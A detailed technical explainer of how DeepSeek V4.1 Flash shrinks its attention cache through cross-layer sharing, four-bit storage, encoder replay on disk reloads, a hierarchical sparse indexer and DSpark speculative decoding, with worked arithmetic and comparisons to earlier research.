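Tirmazi also tested the designs on small models, each with eight layers and about 14 million parameters, that predict the next room in a simple video game. The standard model and the CED model both stored 16 lists of numbers per token, while a YOCO-style model stored two. The YOCO-style model could hold 128 steps of the game in the same amount of memory that held only 16 steps for each of the other two. CED did speed up prefill, from 14.5 to 9.8 milliseconds for 128 steps. Decoding one step took nearly the same time, 5.7 milliseconds for the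 standard model and 5.9 for CED.

These small models have ordinary attention in the encoder and no sliding windows in the decoder, so we can't infer much about V4.1 Flash from their timings. The point about memory does apply to V4.1 Flash. If each of the 20 decoder layers used its own projection, the service would have to store 20 sets of decoder entries for the whole context. V4.1 Flash stores only one set, because 19 of those layers read the entries layer 21 produces. This sharing is part of CSA2.

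## How does V4.1 Flash fit a token's context into 890 bytes?

Only four of V4.1 Flash's 40 layers store entries for the whole context. The other layers with global attention read those entries. V4.1 Flash also stores each number in a main entry with about half as many bits as V4-Flash did. Together, the two changes reduce the global KV from about 3,500 bytes per token to 890.

### Full, Reindex and Reuse layers

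A layer that reads a selection of the context needs main entries to read, indexer keys to rank them by, and a list of the 512 entries that ranked highest. In V4-Flash, each CSA layer produced all of these itself. In CSA2, a layer can take some of them from an earlier layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three modes, and DeepSeek fixed the mode of each layer when it designed the model:

| | Full | Reindex | Reuse |
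|---|---|---|---|
| Main entries | Computes and stores | Reuses | Reuses |
| Indexer keys | Computes and stores | Reuses | Doesn't need them |
| Indexer queries | Computes | Computes | Doesn't need them |
| Selection of 512 entries | Makes a new one | Makes a new one | Reuses |
| Main queries | Computes | Computes | Computes |
| Sliding-window keys and values | Computes and stores | Computes and stores | Computes and stores |

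A Reindex layer ranks the same keys as the Full layer before it, but with new queries, so it can select different entries. This takes some computation but no extra memory for the context.

A Reuse layer reads the same 512 entries as the layer whose selection it reuses. But its 64 query heads compute their queries from a later version of the token, so they weight the entries differently and produce a different output.

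### Which layers store the context

The first two layers have only a sliding window, as in V4-Flash. DeepSeek divided the other 18 encoder layers into three groups of six and the 20 decoder layers into five groups of four:

| Layers | Tokens per entry (m) | Modes | Sets of global KV stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | – | Sliding window only | 0 |
| 3–8 | 2 | 1 Full, 5 Reuse | 1 |
| 9–14 | 2 | 1 Full, 5 Reuse | 1 |
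| 15–20 | 2 | 1 Full, 5 Reuse | 1 |
| 21–24 | 1 | 1 Full, 3 Reuse | 1 |
| 25–40 | 1 | Four groups, each with 1 Reindex and 3 Reuse | 0 |

The four layers that store global KV are therefore layers 3, 9, 15 and 21. vLLM's guide to the model lists them as 2, 8, 14 and 20 because its numbering starts at zero. Of the remaining layers, four are Reindex layers and 30 are Reuse layers.

Suppose the model is writing a token after 50,000 tokens of context. Layer 21 projects the output of layer 20 into a main entry, makes an indexer key from that entry and stores both. It then scores the earlier entries and selects 512 of them, which layers 22 to 24 also read. Layer 25 computes new indexer queries and makes a new selection, which layers 26 to 28 reuse. This pattern repeats every four layers through layer 40, so the decoder makes five selections for the token, all from the entries that layer 21 stored.

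This sharing complicates training because DeepSeek spreads the layers over several groups of GPUs, so a layer may run in a different group from the layer whose entries it reads. The training system sends shared entries and selections from one group to the next. It also keeps synchronized copies of an indexer wherever layers need it, and holds shared data in memory until every layer that needs it has used it.

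### Less merging than in V4-Flash

V4-Flash's most detailed record of distant text had one entry for every four tokens. V4.1 Flash uses one entry for every two tokens in the encoder and one for every token in the decoder. If each of its 38 layers with global attention (18 in the encoder and 20 in the decoder) stored its own entries, the model would need 18 × ½ + 20 × 1 = 29 entries per token, compared with about 5.4 in V4-Flash. Sharing entries between layers reduces the 29 to 2.5.

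The merging itself is also simpler. CSA2 drops V4-Flash's overlap between blocks and its learned position bias, so an entry in the encoder combines just two candidates:

entry i = S₂ᵢ ⊙ C₂ᵢ + S₂ᵢ₊₁ ⊙ C₂ᵢ₊₁

C stands for the two tokens' candidates and S for their weights, which add up to one for each of the 512 places in the list. With m = 1 there is only one candidate, so its weight is always one and the layer stores it without merging. CSA2 also makes the indexer key by projecting the finished main entry down to 128 numbers, instead of running a second merge. DeepSeek says these simplifications make training more efficient.

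The decoder can now look up any earlier token individually, but each selection covers less text. A selection of 512 entries covers 512 tokens in the decoder and 1,024 in the encoder, compared with 2,048 in a CSA layer of V4-Flash. The decoder makes five selections, so it can reach at most 2,560 distant tokens for each token it processes. V4.1 Flash also lacks an equivalent of V4-Flash's HCA layers, which read a coarse version of the entire context, so outside the sliding window the model can use only what the indexers select.

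### Earlier work on sharing between layers

Several research groups had already shared keys, values or selections between layers. Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, trained 20-layer models with about a billion parameters, in which some layers had no keys and values of their own and read those of an earlier layer. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. All the models below have one KV head:

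| Design | Cache bytes per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer stores its own keys and values | 10,240 | 13.54 |
| The same, with keys and values half as long | 5,120 | 13.81 |
| Neighbouring layers share in pairs | 5,120 | 13.60 |
| Nine upper layers share one set | 5,632 | 13.75 |
| Ten lower layers share one set | 5,632 | 14.03 |

Sharing between pairs of layers halved the cache while raising perplexity only slightly, and it worked better than shortening the keys and values. Groups of three or four layers did worse than pairs when the caches were the same size. V4.1 Flash shares among six layers in the encoder and 20 in the decoder, so the results from these small models don't show whether sharing on that scale works. They do give some support to the way DeepSeek distributed the sharing, because wide sharing did much less damage in the upper layers and V4.1 Flash shares most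 widely in its upper half.

Brandon and colleagues also pointed out that each layer still had to read the whole shared cache from memory. Reading only selected entries avoids this, but each layer then needs a selection. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens in a model with the kind of sparse attention that DeepSeek used in V3.2. In a model with 30 billion parameters, they removed three quarters of the indexers, which make the selections, with negligible loss of quality. DeepSeek objects that sharing selections alone saves no storage for main KV, since each layer still keeps its own entries.

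In V4.1 Flash, 8 of the 38 layers with global attention make their own selection. That is slightly less than the quarter that Bai and colleagues kept, but well above the level at which their method, IndexCache, fails. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that IndexCache broke down when only one in 16 indexers remained in Z.ai's GLM-5 and one in 32 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Each result comes from a single run.

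*You Only Index Once* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) shares both the cache and the selection. It adds a single indexer to YOCO, the design that inspired V4.1 Flash's encoder-decoder split, and uses it for all 16 upper layers of a 32-layer model. The indexer learns from the average of those layers' attention weights, so it favours tokens that matter to many layers. DeepSeek argues that using one selection throughout a network limits performance. For instance, the indexer could easily leave out a token that only one or two layers need.

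Sun, Zhang and colleagues found little sign of such a limit. Their model scored 47.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a standard Transformer scored 43.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their model scored 51.3% and the Transformer 52.7%. But their models had only 4 billion parameters and selected up to 2,048 tokens. V4.1 Flash selects only 512 entries at a time, so a single list would have less room for the entries useful to different layers. Its decoder also shares one cache, but the Reindex layers refresh the selection every four layers.

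*HySparse* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Xiaomi, used full attention in place of an indexer. In its 49-layer model with 80 billion parameters, five layers attend to every earlier token. The attention weights in those five layers show which tokens matter most, and the layers that follow reuse both the selection and the stored keys and values. This reduced the cache nearly tenfold compared with full attention in every layer, and the model did about as well or better on most of the general tests reported. DeepSeek criticizes the design for still depending on full attention layers, whose computation grows with the length of the text.

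Each layer still keeps its own keys and values for the sliding window, rather than sharing them. Gao and colleagues had found separate local keys and values essential in HySparse. They suggested that shared entries are good for finding distant information but may lack the local detail a layer needs to continue a sentence. The evidence has since become less clear. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, removed the separate window and always included the last 128 tokens in the selection. It scored about as well as HySparse on general tests and better on long texts, although the team also changed other parts of the design. Without separate local keys and values in its upper half, HySparse2 can skip that half entirely during prefill and needs no replay.

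### Storing each number in four bits

V4-Flash used a mix of FP8 and BF16 for its main entries. V4.1 Flash stores all 512 numbers in a four-bit format called E2M1, with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa. The format can represent only these magnitudes, each with a plus or minus sign:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

To cover a wider range, the software gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale, an eight-bit number by which the model multiplies the stored values when it reads them. Suppose the largest number in a group is 3 and the scale is 0.5. The software divides each number by the scale before storing it, so 3 is stored as 6. If the group also contains 1.3, that becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the model later reads it as 1.5. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

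The groups are small because one large number reduces the precision of every other number in its group. According to NVIDIA, the two main formats of this kind are MXFP4, which has one scale for every 32 numbers, and NVIDIA's own NVFP4, which has one for every 16 and allows finer steps between scale values. DeepSeek's format for main entries follows NVFP4. It uses 16 more bytes per entry than MXFP4 would, but DeepSeek found it more accurate.

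The indexer keys remain in MXFP4, as in V4-Flash. The indexer multiplies its queries and keys directly in FP4, so DeepSeek wanted a standard format that many chips support. The main entries don't need such a format, because the software converts them back to a wider one before attention. Storing them in FP4 therefore saves memory but doesn't speed up the multiplication in attention.

Standard NVFP4 has another scale for the whole table of numbers, in case the group scales can't cover its range. DeepSeek left it out because the main entries never get large enough to need it. Before storing an entry, the model normalizes it so that the squares of its 512 numbers average about one, and therefore add up to about 512. Even if a single number accounted for the entire sum, it could be no larger than

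√512 ≈ 22.6

Rotating some of the numbers to mark the position doesn't change this sum, so the limit still holds. The largest group scale is 448 and the largest E2M1 value is 6, so the format can represent numbers up to 448 × 6 = 2,688. The largest value DeepSeek saw in training was about 10.

Rounding is a bigger problem than range. If a group contains a 10, its scale must be about 1.7, and any number in the group below roughly 0.4 rounds to zero. This loses a lot when a typical number is around one. Singh reports that keys in language models often have a few places with very large values, which cause most of the rounding error. With simple methods, quality declines faster once the cache uses fewer than four bits per number.

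DeepSeek therefore simulated rounding the entries to FP4 during post-training, so the rest of the network could adjust to the errors. V4-Flash already used this technique, called quantization-aware training, for the indexer, and V4.1 Flash extends it to the main entries. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of performance from the FP4 cache. It also tried rounding the entries before applying the rotation, as some earlier methods do for accuracy, but the gain was marginal and the model would have had to rotate the entries again at each decode step.

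The sliding-window entries stay in FP8 because DeepSeek found them more sensitive to rounding. Shrinking them would also save less memory, since each layer keeps them for only 128 tokens.

### Where the 890 bytes come from

The published configuration is enough to work out the total. The following breakdown is arithmetic from that configuration.

A main entry has 512 numbers of half a byte each, plus 32 one-byte scales. An indexer key is the same size as in V4-Flash:

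main entry: 256 + 32 = 288 bytes

indexer key: 64 + 4 = 68 bytes

Each stored entry has one key, so a pair takes 356 bytes. In the encoder, two tokens share each pair:

| Part of the model | Layers that store global KV | Pairs per token in each | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3 | ½ | 534 |
| Decoder | 1 | 1 | 356 |
| Total | 4 | 2.5 in all | 890 |

The result matches DeepSeek's figure exactly, but only because each part uses a different FP4 format. The total would be 850 bytes if the main entries were also in MXFP4, or 900 bytes if the indexer keys also had one scale for every 16 numbers.

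### Why the cache is a quarter of V4-Flash's

V4.1 Flash stores fewer entries per token, and each entry is smaller. The first factor contributes slightly more to the saving:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entries per token | 5.41 | 2.5 | 2.2 times |
| Average bytes per entry, with its indexer key | 650 | 356 | 1.8 times |
| Global KV per token | 3,514 bytes | 890 bytes | 3.9 times |

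The split is almost the same if we apply each change to V4-Flash separately. The new layout with V4-Flash's number formats would need 2.5 × (584 + 68) = 1,630 bytes per token, and the new formats with V4-Flash's layout would need about 1,910 bytes. Either change alone would have roughly halved the cache.

The 2.2-fold reduction in the number of entries is the net result of two opposing changes. Less merging alone would have increased the number 5.4-fold, from 5.41 to 29, but sharing reduced it 11.6-fold. DeepSeek could have made the cache even smaller by merging as heavily as before, but it used much of the saving from sharing to keep a more detailed record of the text.

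The remaining merging still saves memory. If the encoder stored an entry for every token, the model would need four pairs per token, or 1,424 bytes instead of 890. V4.1 Flash also uses smaller entries and shares them across layers, and merging saves the least of the three. Merging pairs in the decoder as well would have saved only another 178 bytes. DeepSeek says that none of the earlier sharing methods it discusses combines all three.

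The saving in entry size comes entirely from the main entries, which shrank from 584 to 288 bytes. The 64 rotated numbers account for about a third of this, since they took 128 bytes in BF16 and now take 32, not counting scales. The indexer keys were already in FP4 and are still 68 bytes each. They now make up 19% of the global KV, compared with 10% in V4-Flash, so shrinking them would now save a larger share of it.

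### How much context fits in a GPU's memory

V4.1 Flash can handle up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time. At 890 bytes per token, the global KV for a full context takes up 0.93 GB, compared with 3.7 GB for V4-Flash. HySparse2 needs 2.69 GB for a million tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. It stores five sets of keys and values in FP8 and doesn't merge tokens.

A server with 100 GB of HBM left after loading the weights could hold global KV for about 112 million tokens, enough for 107 conversations at the maximum length. With V4-Flash's cache, it could hold about 28 million tokens, enough for 27 such conversations.

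The sliding window reduces V4.1 Flash's memory advantage over V4-Flash at shorter contexts. If V4.1 Flash still uses V4-Flash's layout of 584 bytes for each local entry, the window takes up about 3 MB per request, as much as the global KV for 3,400 tokens. At 32,700 tokens, the average in Wu and colleagues' coding tasks, 100 GB would hold about 3,100 requests with V4.1 Flash, 3.7 times the roughly 850 it would hold with V4-Flash. At 3,400 tokens, the ratio would fall to about 2.5.

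People who run the model themselves may need more than 890 bytes per token. vLLM's guide reports that 38.5 GiB of cache memory per Nvidia H200 GPU holds about 20 million tokens, or nearly 2,070 bytes per token. The guide doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that vLLM stores the main entries in a wider format than DeepSeek does. Its settings for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, for example, specify an FP8 cache. With V4-Flash's 584-byte main entries and 132-byte FP8 indexer keys, V4.1 Flash's layout would take 1,790 bytes per token, which would account for most of the gap. Operators planning a server will therefore get a more reliable estimate by measuring how many tokens fit in its memory than by dividing the free space by 890.

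## How does the context saved on disk shrink to one eighth?

V4.1 Flash saves only its global KV on SSD, and this KV is a quarter of its size in V4-Flash. V4-Flash also saved snapshots of its sliding windows on SSD, which filled nearly half of the saved cache. Removing these snapshots and shrinking the global KV together reduce the saved cache to roughly an eighth of its former size. The service now keeps window snapshots in host memory for a few minutes, and rebuilds the window approximately if a request arrives after that.

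### The life of a saved prefix

DeepSeek introduced disk caching in August 2024 for requests that begin with the same text as an earlier one (DeepSeek, 2024). The service writes a request's cache to SSD within seconds of processing the request. According to DeepSeek's guide *Context Caching*, which describes the service as it was with V4, it deletes unused caches, usually after a few hours to a few days.

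*Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source program vLLM moves the cache between GPU and SSD. vLLM first copies a piece of the cache to host memory, which frees the GPU memory at once, and then writes the piece to SSD in the background. It derives each file's name from the tokens the file covers, so it can find the file again when a later request contains the same tokens. To load a piece, vLLM reads it from SSD into host memory, and only then reserves GPU memory and copies the piece there.

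With V4-Flash, a cache hit could end only where the service had saved a window snapshot, mainly at the end of an input or an output. In an example from DeepSeek's guide, a user sends a financial report with a question, then the same report with a different question. The second request gets no cache hit because the saved window is from the end of the first question. The service then detects that the two requests share a beginning and saves that part separately, so a third question about the report gets a hit. For long texts, the service also saved the cache at fixed intervals.

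### Why the windows took up so much space

A window covers only 128 tokens, but V4-Flash kept it unmerged in all 43 layers, so each snapshot took up about 3.2 MB, an estimate based on the 584-byte entry layout. Every turn, however short, added two snapshots totaling 6.4 MB, as much as the global KV for about 1,800 tokens. If a turn added less text than that, input and output combined, the windows made up more than half of what the service saved for it.

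Window snapshots also accumulated on disk. By the end of an average run of the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues measured, V4-Flash would have stored about 1 GB of them, along with 0.24 GB of global KV. The service needed only the latest snapshot to continue the run.

### Days for one kind of data, minutes for the other

DeepSeek found that global KV stays useful much longer than window snapshots. Users may return to the same document or conversation days later, so global KV is worth keeping for a long time. A window snapshot is useful for only a few minutes during an active session, and is normally not needed once the next turn begins or the session ends.

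V4's service nevertheless kept both on SSD for about the same length of time. It deleted whatever had gone unused the longest, and DeepSeek provided enough SSD space to keep both for more than 72 hours under typical traffic.

Under the new arrangement in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, global KV stays on SSD and is now guaranteed to last at least 72 hours. The encoder's window snapshots go into a shared pool that uses 10% of each machine's host memory, and they expire after a few minutes.

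The pool can be small because the space it needs depends on how long each snapshot stays:

space = snapshots saved per minute × size of a snapshot × minutes kept

DeepSeek gives the lifetime only as "minutes". If it were ten minutes, the pool would need 1/432 of the space needed to keep the same snapshots for 72 hours. Each snapshot is also smaller than before because it covers only the 20 encoder layers. With V4-Flash's entry layout, it would take up about 1.5 MB. A machine with 1 TB of host memory would contribute 100 GB to the pool, enough for about 67,000 snapshots. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the pool is large enough in practice for the vast majority of active sessions.

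### What happens when the window is missing

Suppose a user returns the next day to a conversation of 50,000 tokens, numbered from 0, and adds 500 new ones. The global KV is still on SSD, but the window snapshot has expired. The service then uses what DeepSeek calls Encoder SWA Bounded Replay:

1. It loads the global KV for tokens 0 to 49,999, about 44.5 MB.
2. It sends the last 128 of those tokens, 49,872 to 49,999, through the encoder again, together with the 500 new tokens.
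3. The 128 replayed tokens produce new local keys and values in each encoder layer. The model reads their saved global entries but doesn't recompute or overwrite them.
4. The 500 new tokens produce both local and global KV, and the service can save their global entries for later requests.
5. The last 128 of the new tokens continue through the decoder, as in any other prefill.

The missing snapshot adds 128 × 20 = 2,560 token-layers of work, 20% more than the same request would need with the snapshot. V4-Flash's exact replay of 5,504 tokens took about 70 times as much computation as this added work, measured by active parameters. DeepSeek can let snapshots expire early because replacing a missing one now takes so little computation.

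As with replay in the decoder, the rebuilt window is only approximate, because the replayed tokens lack some of their earlier local context. The first new tokens attend to the window's slightly altered entries, so their states change a little too, including the global entries they add to the cache.

The same conversation can therefore leave slightly different entries in the cache, depending on where the cache hit ended. If the service had found saved KV for only the first 40,000 tokens, it would have replayed the 128 tokens before that point and processed everything after it as new text. The tokens around position 50,000 would have had full windows, and the main inaccuracy would have been around position 40,000.

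These differences can last longer than those from decoder replay. The service discards the decoder's rebuilt window after one answer, but after an encoder replay it can save the new global entries to SSD, where later requests reuse them. A conversation resumed after many long breaks may collect a short stretch of slightly altered entries at each break. DeepSeek reports that encoder replay barely affects response quality. LMSYS has published a quality comparison for decoder replay, but not for encoder replay.

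LMSYS also describes a version of encoder replay that users can turn on in the serving program SGLang. With it on, the prefix cache holds no window snapshots, and SGLang replays the last 128 tokens at every cache hit. This version doesn't work with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check.

With replay, a cache hit also no longer has to end where the service saved a window. In the financial report example, the second question could reuse the saved report without waiting for the service to detect the shared beginning.

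### Where the eighth comes from

DeepSeek's figure is the product of two reductions:

¼ (smaller global KV) × about ½ (no window snapshots) ≈ ⅛

The quarter follows from the design of the two models, while the half depends on DeepSeek's own traffic. With the sizes reconstructed above and two snapshots per turn, the reduction for a turn that adds n tokens is:

reduction = (3,514 n + 6,430,000) / (890 n) ≈ 3.95 + 7,220 / n

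| New tokens per turn | Saved by V4-Flash | Share taken up by windows | Saved by V4.1 Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 | 7.9 MB | 81% | 0.38 MB | 21 times |
| 1,800 | 12.8 MB | 50% | 1.6 MB | 8 times |
| 6,000 | 27.5 MB | 23% | 5.3 MB | 5 times |
| 100,000 | 358 MB | 2% | 89 MB | 4 times |

The reported reduction to one eighth corresponds to turns of about 1,800 tokens. The average turn on DeepSeek's service may be longer, because this formula leaves out the windows that V4 also saved at shared beginnings and at fixed intervals.

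The saved cache would shrink more than eightfold, DeepSeek's figure, on the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues measured, which match the row with 429 tokens. It would shrink less on AgentX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from recorded sessions with coding agents (vLLM, 2026). The median AgentX request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and more than 96% of the input repeats earlier text. A request of that size with 4% new input would add about 6,100 tokens, so the saved cache would shrink only about fivefold. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate.

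The saving also depends on how many snapshots a provider kept before. For models with sliding windows, vLLM keeps one at the end of each prompt and adds one at the end of a shared beginning only when that text appears a second time. With one snapshot per turn instead of two, the saving for a turn of 1,800 tokens would be about sixfold.

The one-eighth figure covers the disk space used by the saved cache, not the new pool in host memory. The amount of data loaded per cache hit falls by less, because V4-Flash loaded only one window snapshot per hit, however many it had saved. For a history of 32,700 tokens, V4-Flash loaded about 118 MB, and V4.1 Flash loads about 29 MB. A service limited by its network connection to storage, like the one Wu and colleagues studied, would therefore gain a factor of four.

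### Tests of saving and reloading the cache

Independent developers have checked that V4.1 Flash works correctly with a reloaded cache, though only on a small scale. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, vLLM's guide to serving the model, describes a test on four H200 GPUs with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. The developers reloaded the cache three times from host memory and three times from disk after restarting the server. Each time, the model produced the same reasoning and answer as it did without a saved cache. It also solved 31 of 32 GSM8K problems.

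The developers of LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for vLLM, ran a similar test on the older V4-Flash. The model solved 95 of 100 GSM8K problems when it computed the cache itself and 96 when it loaded a saved one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither test measured how much disk space the cache took up.

Ozeri and colleagues measured how much a saved cache helps a busy server, using a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two H100 GPUs. Each conversation began with 12,000 tokens and ran for eight rounds of 4,000 tokens. Up to about 64 conversations fit in HBM, so saving the cache elsewhere made little difference. Between 64 and 128 conversations, a server that saved the cache in host memory stayed fast, while one that didn't slowed down sharply. Beyond 128, host memory was also full, and adding an SSD more than doubled the number of input tokens the server could process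 per second. Loading the cache from SSD was slower than loading it from host memory, but much faster than processing the whole conversation again.

With a smaller cache, a server can handle more sessions before it needs this extra storage. SGLang's guide to V4.1 Flash has settings for two AMD MI355X GPUs that fit up to 64 simultaneous agent sessions in GPU memory. vLLM's settings for two Nvidia B300 GPUs also keep the whole cache in GPU memory for up to 64 clients. For 128 or more, they add 50 GiB of host memory per GPU, and vLLM copies entries there only when it has to remove them from GPU memory.

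## Why does each output token cost almost the same at one million tokens as at 4,000?

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, V4.1 Flash needs only about a quarter more computation for an output token at a million tokens of context than at 4,000, although the context is 256 times as long. Most of the work is multiplying the token's numbers by the model's weights, which doesn't depend on how much text came before. Only the indexers' search through the context keeps growing as the context gets longer.

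DeepSeek's figure is a weighted count of multiplications and additions. An operation in BF16 counts as 1, one in FP8 as 0.5 and one in FP4 as 0.25, because halving the number of bits can in principle double the number of operations a chip does per second. The weighting favours V4.1 Flash, since the indexers run in FP4. It is also somewhat idealized. For instance, the expert weights are in FP4, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 numbers no faster than FP8 by FP8.

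Operation counts don't measure speed or cost, because decode often waits for data from memory. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) found that in a small model, Qwen3-8B, the cache made up 0.5% of the data read in a decode step at 512 tokens and 24% at 32,000. The cache's share is larger in a batch, because the requests share the weights but each has its own cache.

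### What grows with the context

For each output token, a layer with global attention reads at most 512 selected entries and 128 recent ones. The first two layers read only the recent ones. Over all 40 layers, the maximum is 38 × 640 + 2 × 128 = 24,576 entries. The model reaches this maximum after about a thousand tokens, so attention itself takes the same amount of work at 4,000 tokens as at a million.

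Choosing the 512 entries takes more work in a longer text, because an indexer has to score every entry. Layer 21 and the four Reindex layers all score the same decoder keys, so a simple version of this design would search them five times for every output token.

### A shortlist for the later layers

V4.1 Flash avoids most of the repeated searching with what DeepSeek calls the Hierarchical Sparse Indexer. For each output token, it works as follows:

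1. Layer 21 scores every earlier position and selects the best 512 for its own attention.
2. It also divides the positions into blocks of eight and gives each block the highest score of any position in it.
3. The 2,048 blocks with the highest scores form a pool of 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 candidate positions.
4. Layers 25, 29, 33 and 37 score only these candidates. Each uses its own queries and selects its own 512.

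Ranking blocks by their highest score rather than their average protects isolated matches. Suppose one token in a block scores 9 and the other seven score 0. The block's average is about 1.1, so it would rank below a block in which every token scores 2. Ranked by highest score, it comes out ahead, and the matching token enters the pool along with its seven neighbours.

The pool needs no extra stored data, because layer 21 computes the scores anyway. LMSYS explains that in the serving program SGLang, the pool always includes the block with the newest position. If the context has 16,384 positions or fewer, the pool contains all of them.

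The disadvantage is that a later layer can't select a token outside the pool, however well it matches that layer's query. At the maximum context, the pool covers only 1.6% of the text. DeepSeek applied the same restriction during post-training so the later indexers could adapt to it. The encoder doesn't use a pool because its three indexers each score a different set of keys, so there is no repeated search to avoid.

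At the maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, the number of positions scored per output token is:

| Layers | With the pool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9 and 15 (one entry for every two tokens) | 1,572,864 | 1,572,864 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 25, 29, 33 and 37 | 65,536 | 4,194,304 |
| Total | 2,686,976 | 6,815,744 |

The pool reduces scoring by 61% at full length, but by only about 31% at 32,700 tokens, the average in Wu and colleagues' coding tasks. Most of the remaining scoring at full length happens in the encoder.

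For each output token, V4-Flash's 21 indexers each scanned one key for every four tokens of context. Together, that was equivalent to 5.25 scans of the whole context (21 ÷ 4), or 5.5 million keys at full length. V4.1 Flash does the equivalent of about 2.6 scans. Its indexers also have 32 heads instead of 64, so each key takes half as many comparisons. Multiplying keys by heads gives 352 million comparisons per output token for V4-Flash and 86 million for V4.1 Flash, about a quarter as many.

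### Reproducing DeepSeek's figure

These counts allow a rough estimate of the total computation, with each FP8 operation counted as half a BF16 operation and each FP4 operation as a quarter. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so 16 billion active parameters take 32 billion operations, or 16 billion weighted operations if they run in FP8. Attention takes 64 × 512 × 4 = 131,072 operations for each entry it reads, assuming they run in BF16. Scoring one position takes 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 operations in FP4, or 2,048 weighted operations. In V4-Flash, scoring a position takes twice as many.

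The table gives weighted operations per output token, in billions:

| | V4-Flash, 4,096 tokens | V4-Flash, 1,048,576 tokens | V4.1 Flash, 4,096 tokens | V4.1 Flash, 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Attention to selected and recent entries | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Attention to all HCA entries | 0.1 | 21.5 | – | – |
| Indexer scores | 0.1 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
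| Total (from unrounded figures) | 15.3 | 59.2 | 19.3 | 24.7 |

The estimate for V4.1 Flash rises by 28%, close to DeepSeek's figure of a quarter, while the estimate for V4-Flash nearly quadruples. DeepSeek also reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation and V4-Flash needs 10%, so V4-Pro needs about 2.7 times as much as V4-Flash. The method used here gives the same ratio.

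About half of the growth in V4-Flash's computation came from the HCA layers that V4.1 Flash dropped, because those layers read every entry with all 64 attention heads. V4.1 Flash also uses a candidate pool, without which its computation would rise by about 72% instead of 28%.

The indexers' low precision also keeps the increase small. If every operation counted equally regardless of precision, V4.1 Flash's increase would be about 60%. On a chip that can't multiply FP4 numbers faster than FP8 numbers, the increase would therefore be steeper than DeepSeek's curve suggests.

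### From operations to speed

As the context grows, the amount of cache that V4.1 Flash reads per output token grows much faster than its computation. At 4,096 tokens, it reads about 10 MB. At full length, it reads about 190 MB, almost all of it indexer keys of 68 bytes each. These figures assume V4-Flash's layout for the sliding window. V4-Flash would read about 480 MB at full length.

For a single request, even 190 MB is little compared with the roughly 12 GB of active weights. It matters more when hundreds of long requests share those weights. Using several GPUs doesn't necessarily divide this reading among them. When SGLang splits each layer across GPUs, it gives every GPU all 32 indexer heads. LMSYS explains that dividing the heads wouldn't reduce the number of keys each GPU has to read, and would require the GPUs to exchange scores.

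LMSYS (2026) measured V4's decoding speed in SGLang with contexts of 4,000 and 900,000 tokens. At the longer length, speed fell by less than 10%, from 199 to 180 tokens per second on B200 GPUs and from 266 to 240 on H200s. By the estimate above, either V4 model would need more than twice as many operations per token at that length, so arithmetic was evidently not the main limit in those tests. The slower growth in V4.1 Flash's operation count is therefore likely to help most when a server handles many long requests at once and its arithmetic units are busy.

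### DSpark drafts five tokens at a time

Speculative decoding gives work to arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. V4.1 Flash uses a method called DSpark, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, developed for DeepSeek's models. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A small draft model with three layers and a 128-token window predicts the next five tokens in a single pass.
2. A still smaller component goes through the predictions in order and adjusts each one to the draft token before it. Otherwise, a model that considers both "of course" and "no problem" could draft "of problem".
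3. Another component estimates how likely the main model is to accept each token if it has accepted all the earlier ones.
4. A scheduler decides how many of the five tokens to check.
5. The main model processes those tokens together, keeps them up to the first rejection and adds one token of its own.

The main model accepts a draft token x with this probability:

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the main model assigns to token x, and q(x) is the probability the draft model assigned to it. If the main model rejects a token, it draws a replacement in a way that corrects for the draft model's errors. The output therefore follows the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so DSpark speeds up the model without reducing its accuracy.

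The number of draft tokens worth checking depends on how busy the server is. Suppose the acceptance estimates for the first three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The third token is kept only if the main model accepts all three, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Checking it takes almost no extra time on a quiet server, but on a busy one it takes up space that another request could use for a token more likely to be accepted. The scheduler compares draft tokens across all requests, using a table of how fast the server runs at each batch size, and checks the number that should produce the most output per second.

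Later draft tokens are often rejected. When vLLM (2026) implemented this kind of scheduling for V4-Pro with seven draft tokens, the first was accepted more than 70% of the time and the last less than 10%. Adjusting the number of tokens checked worked better than always checking the same number, across the whole range from one to 256 simultaneous requests.

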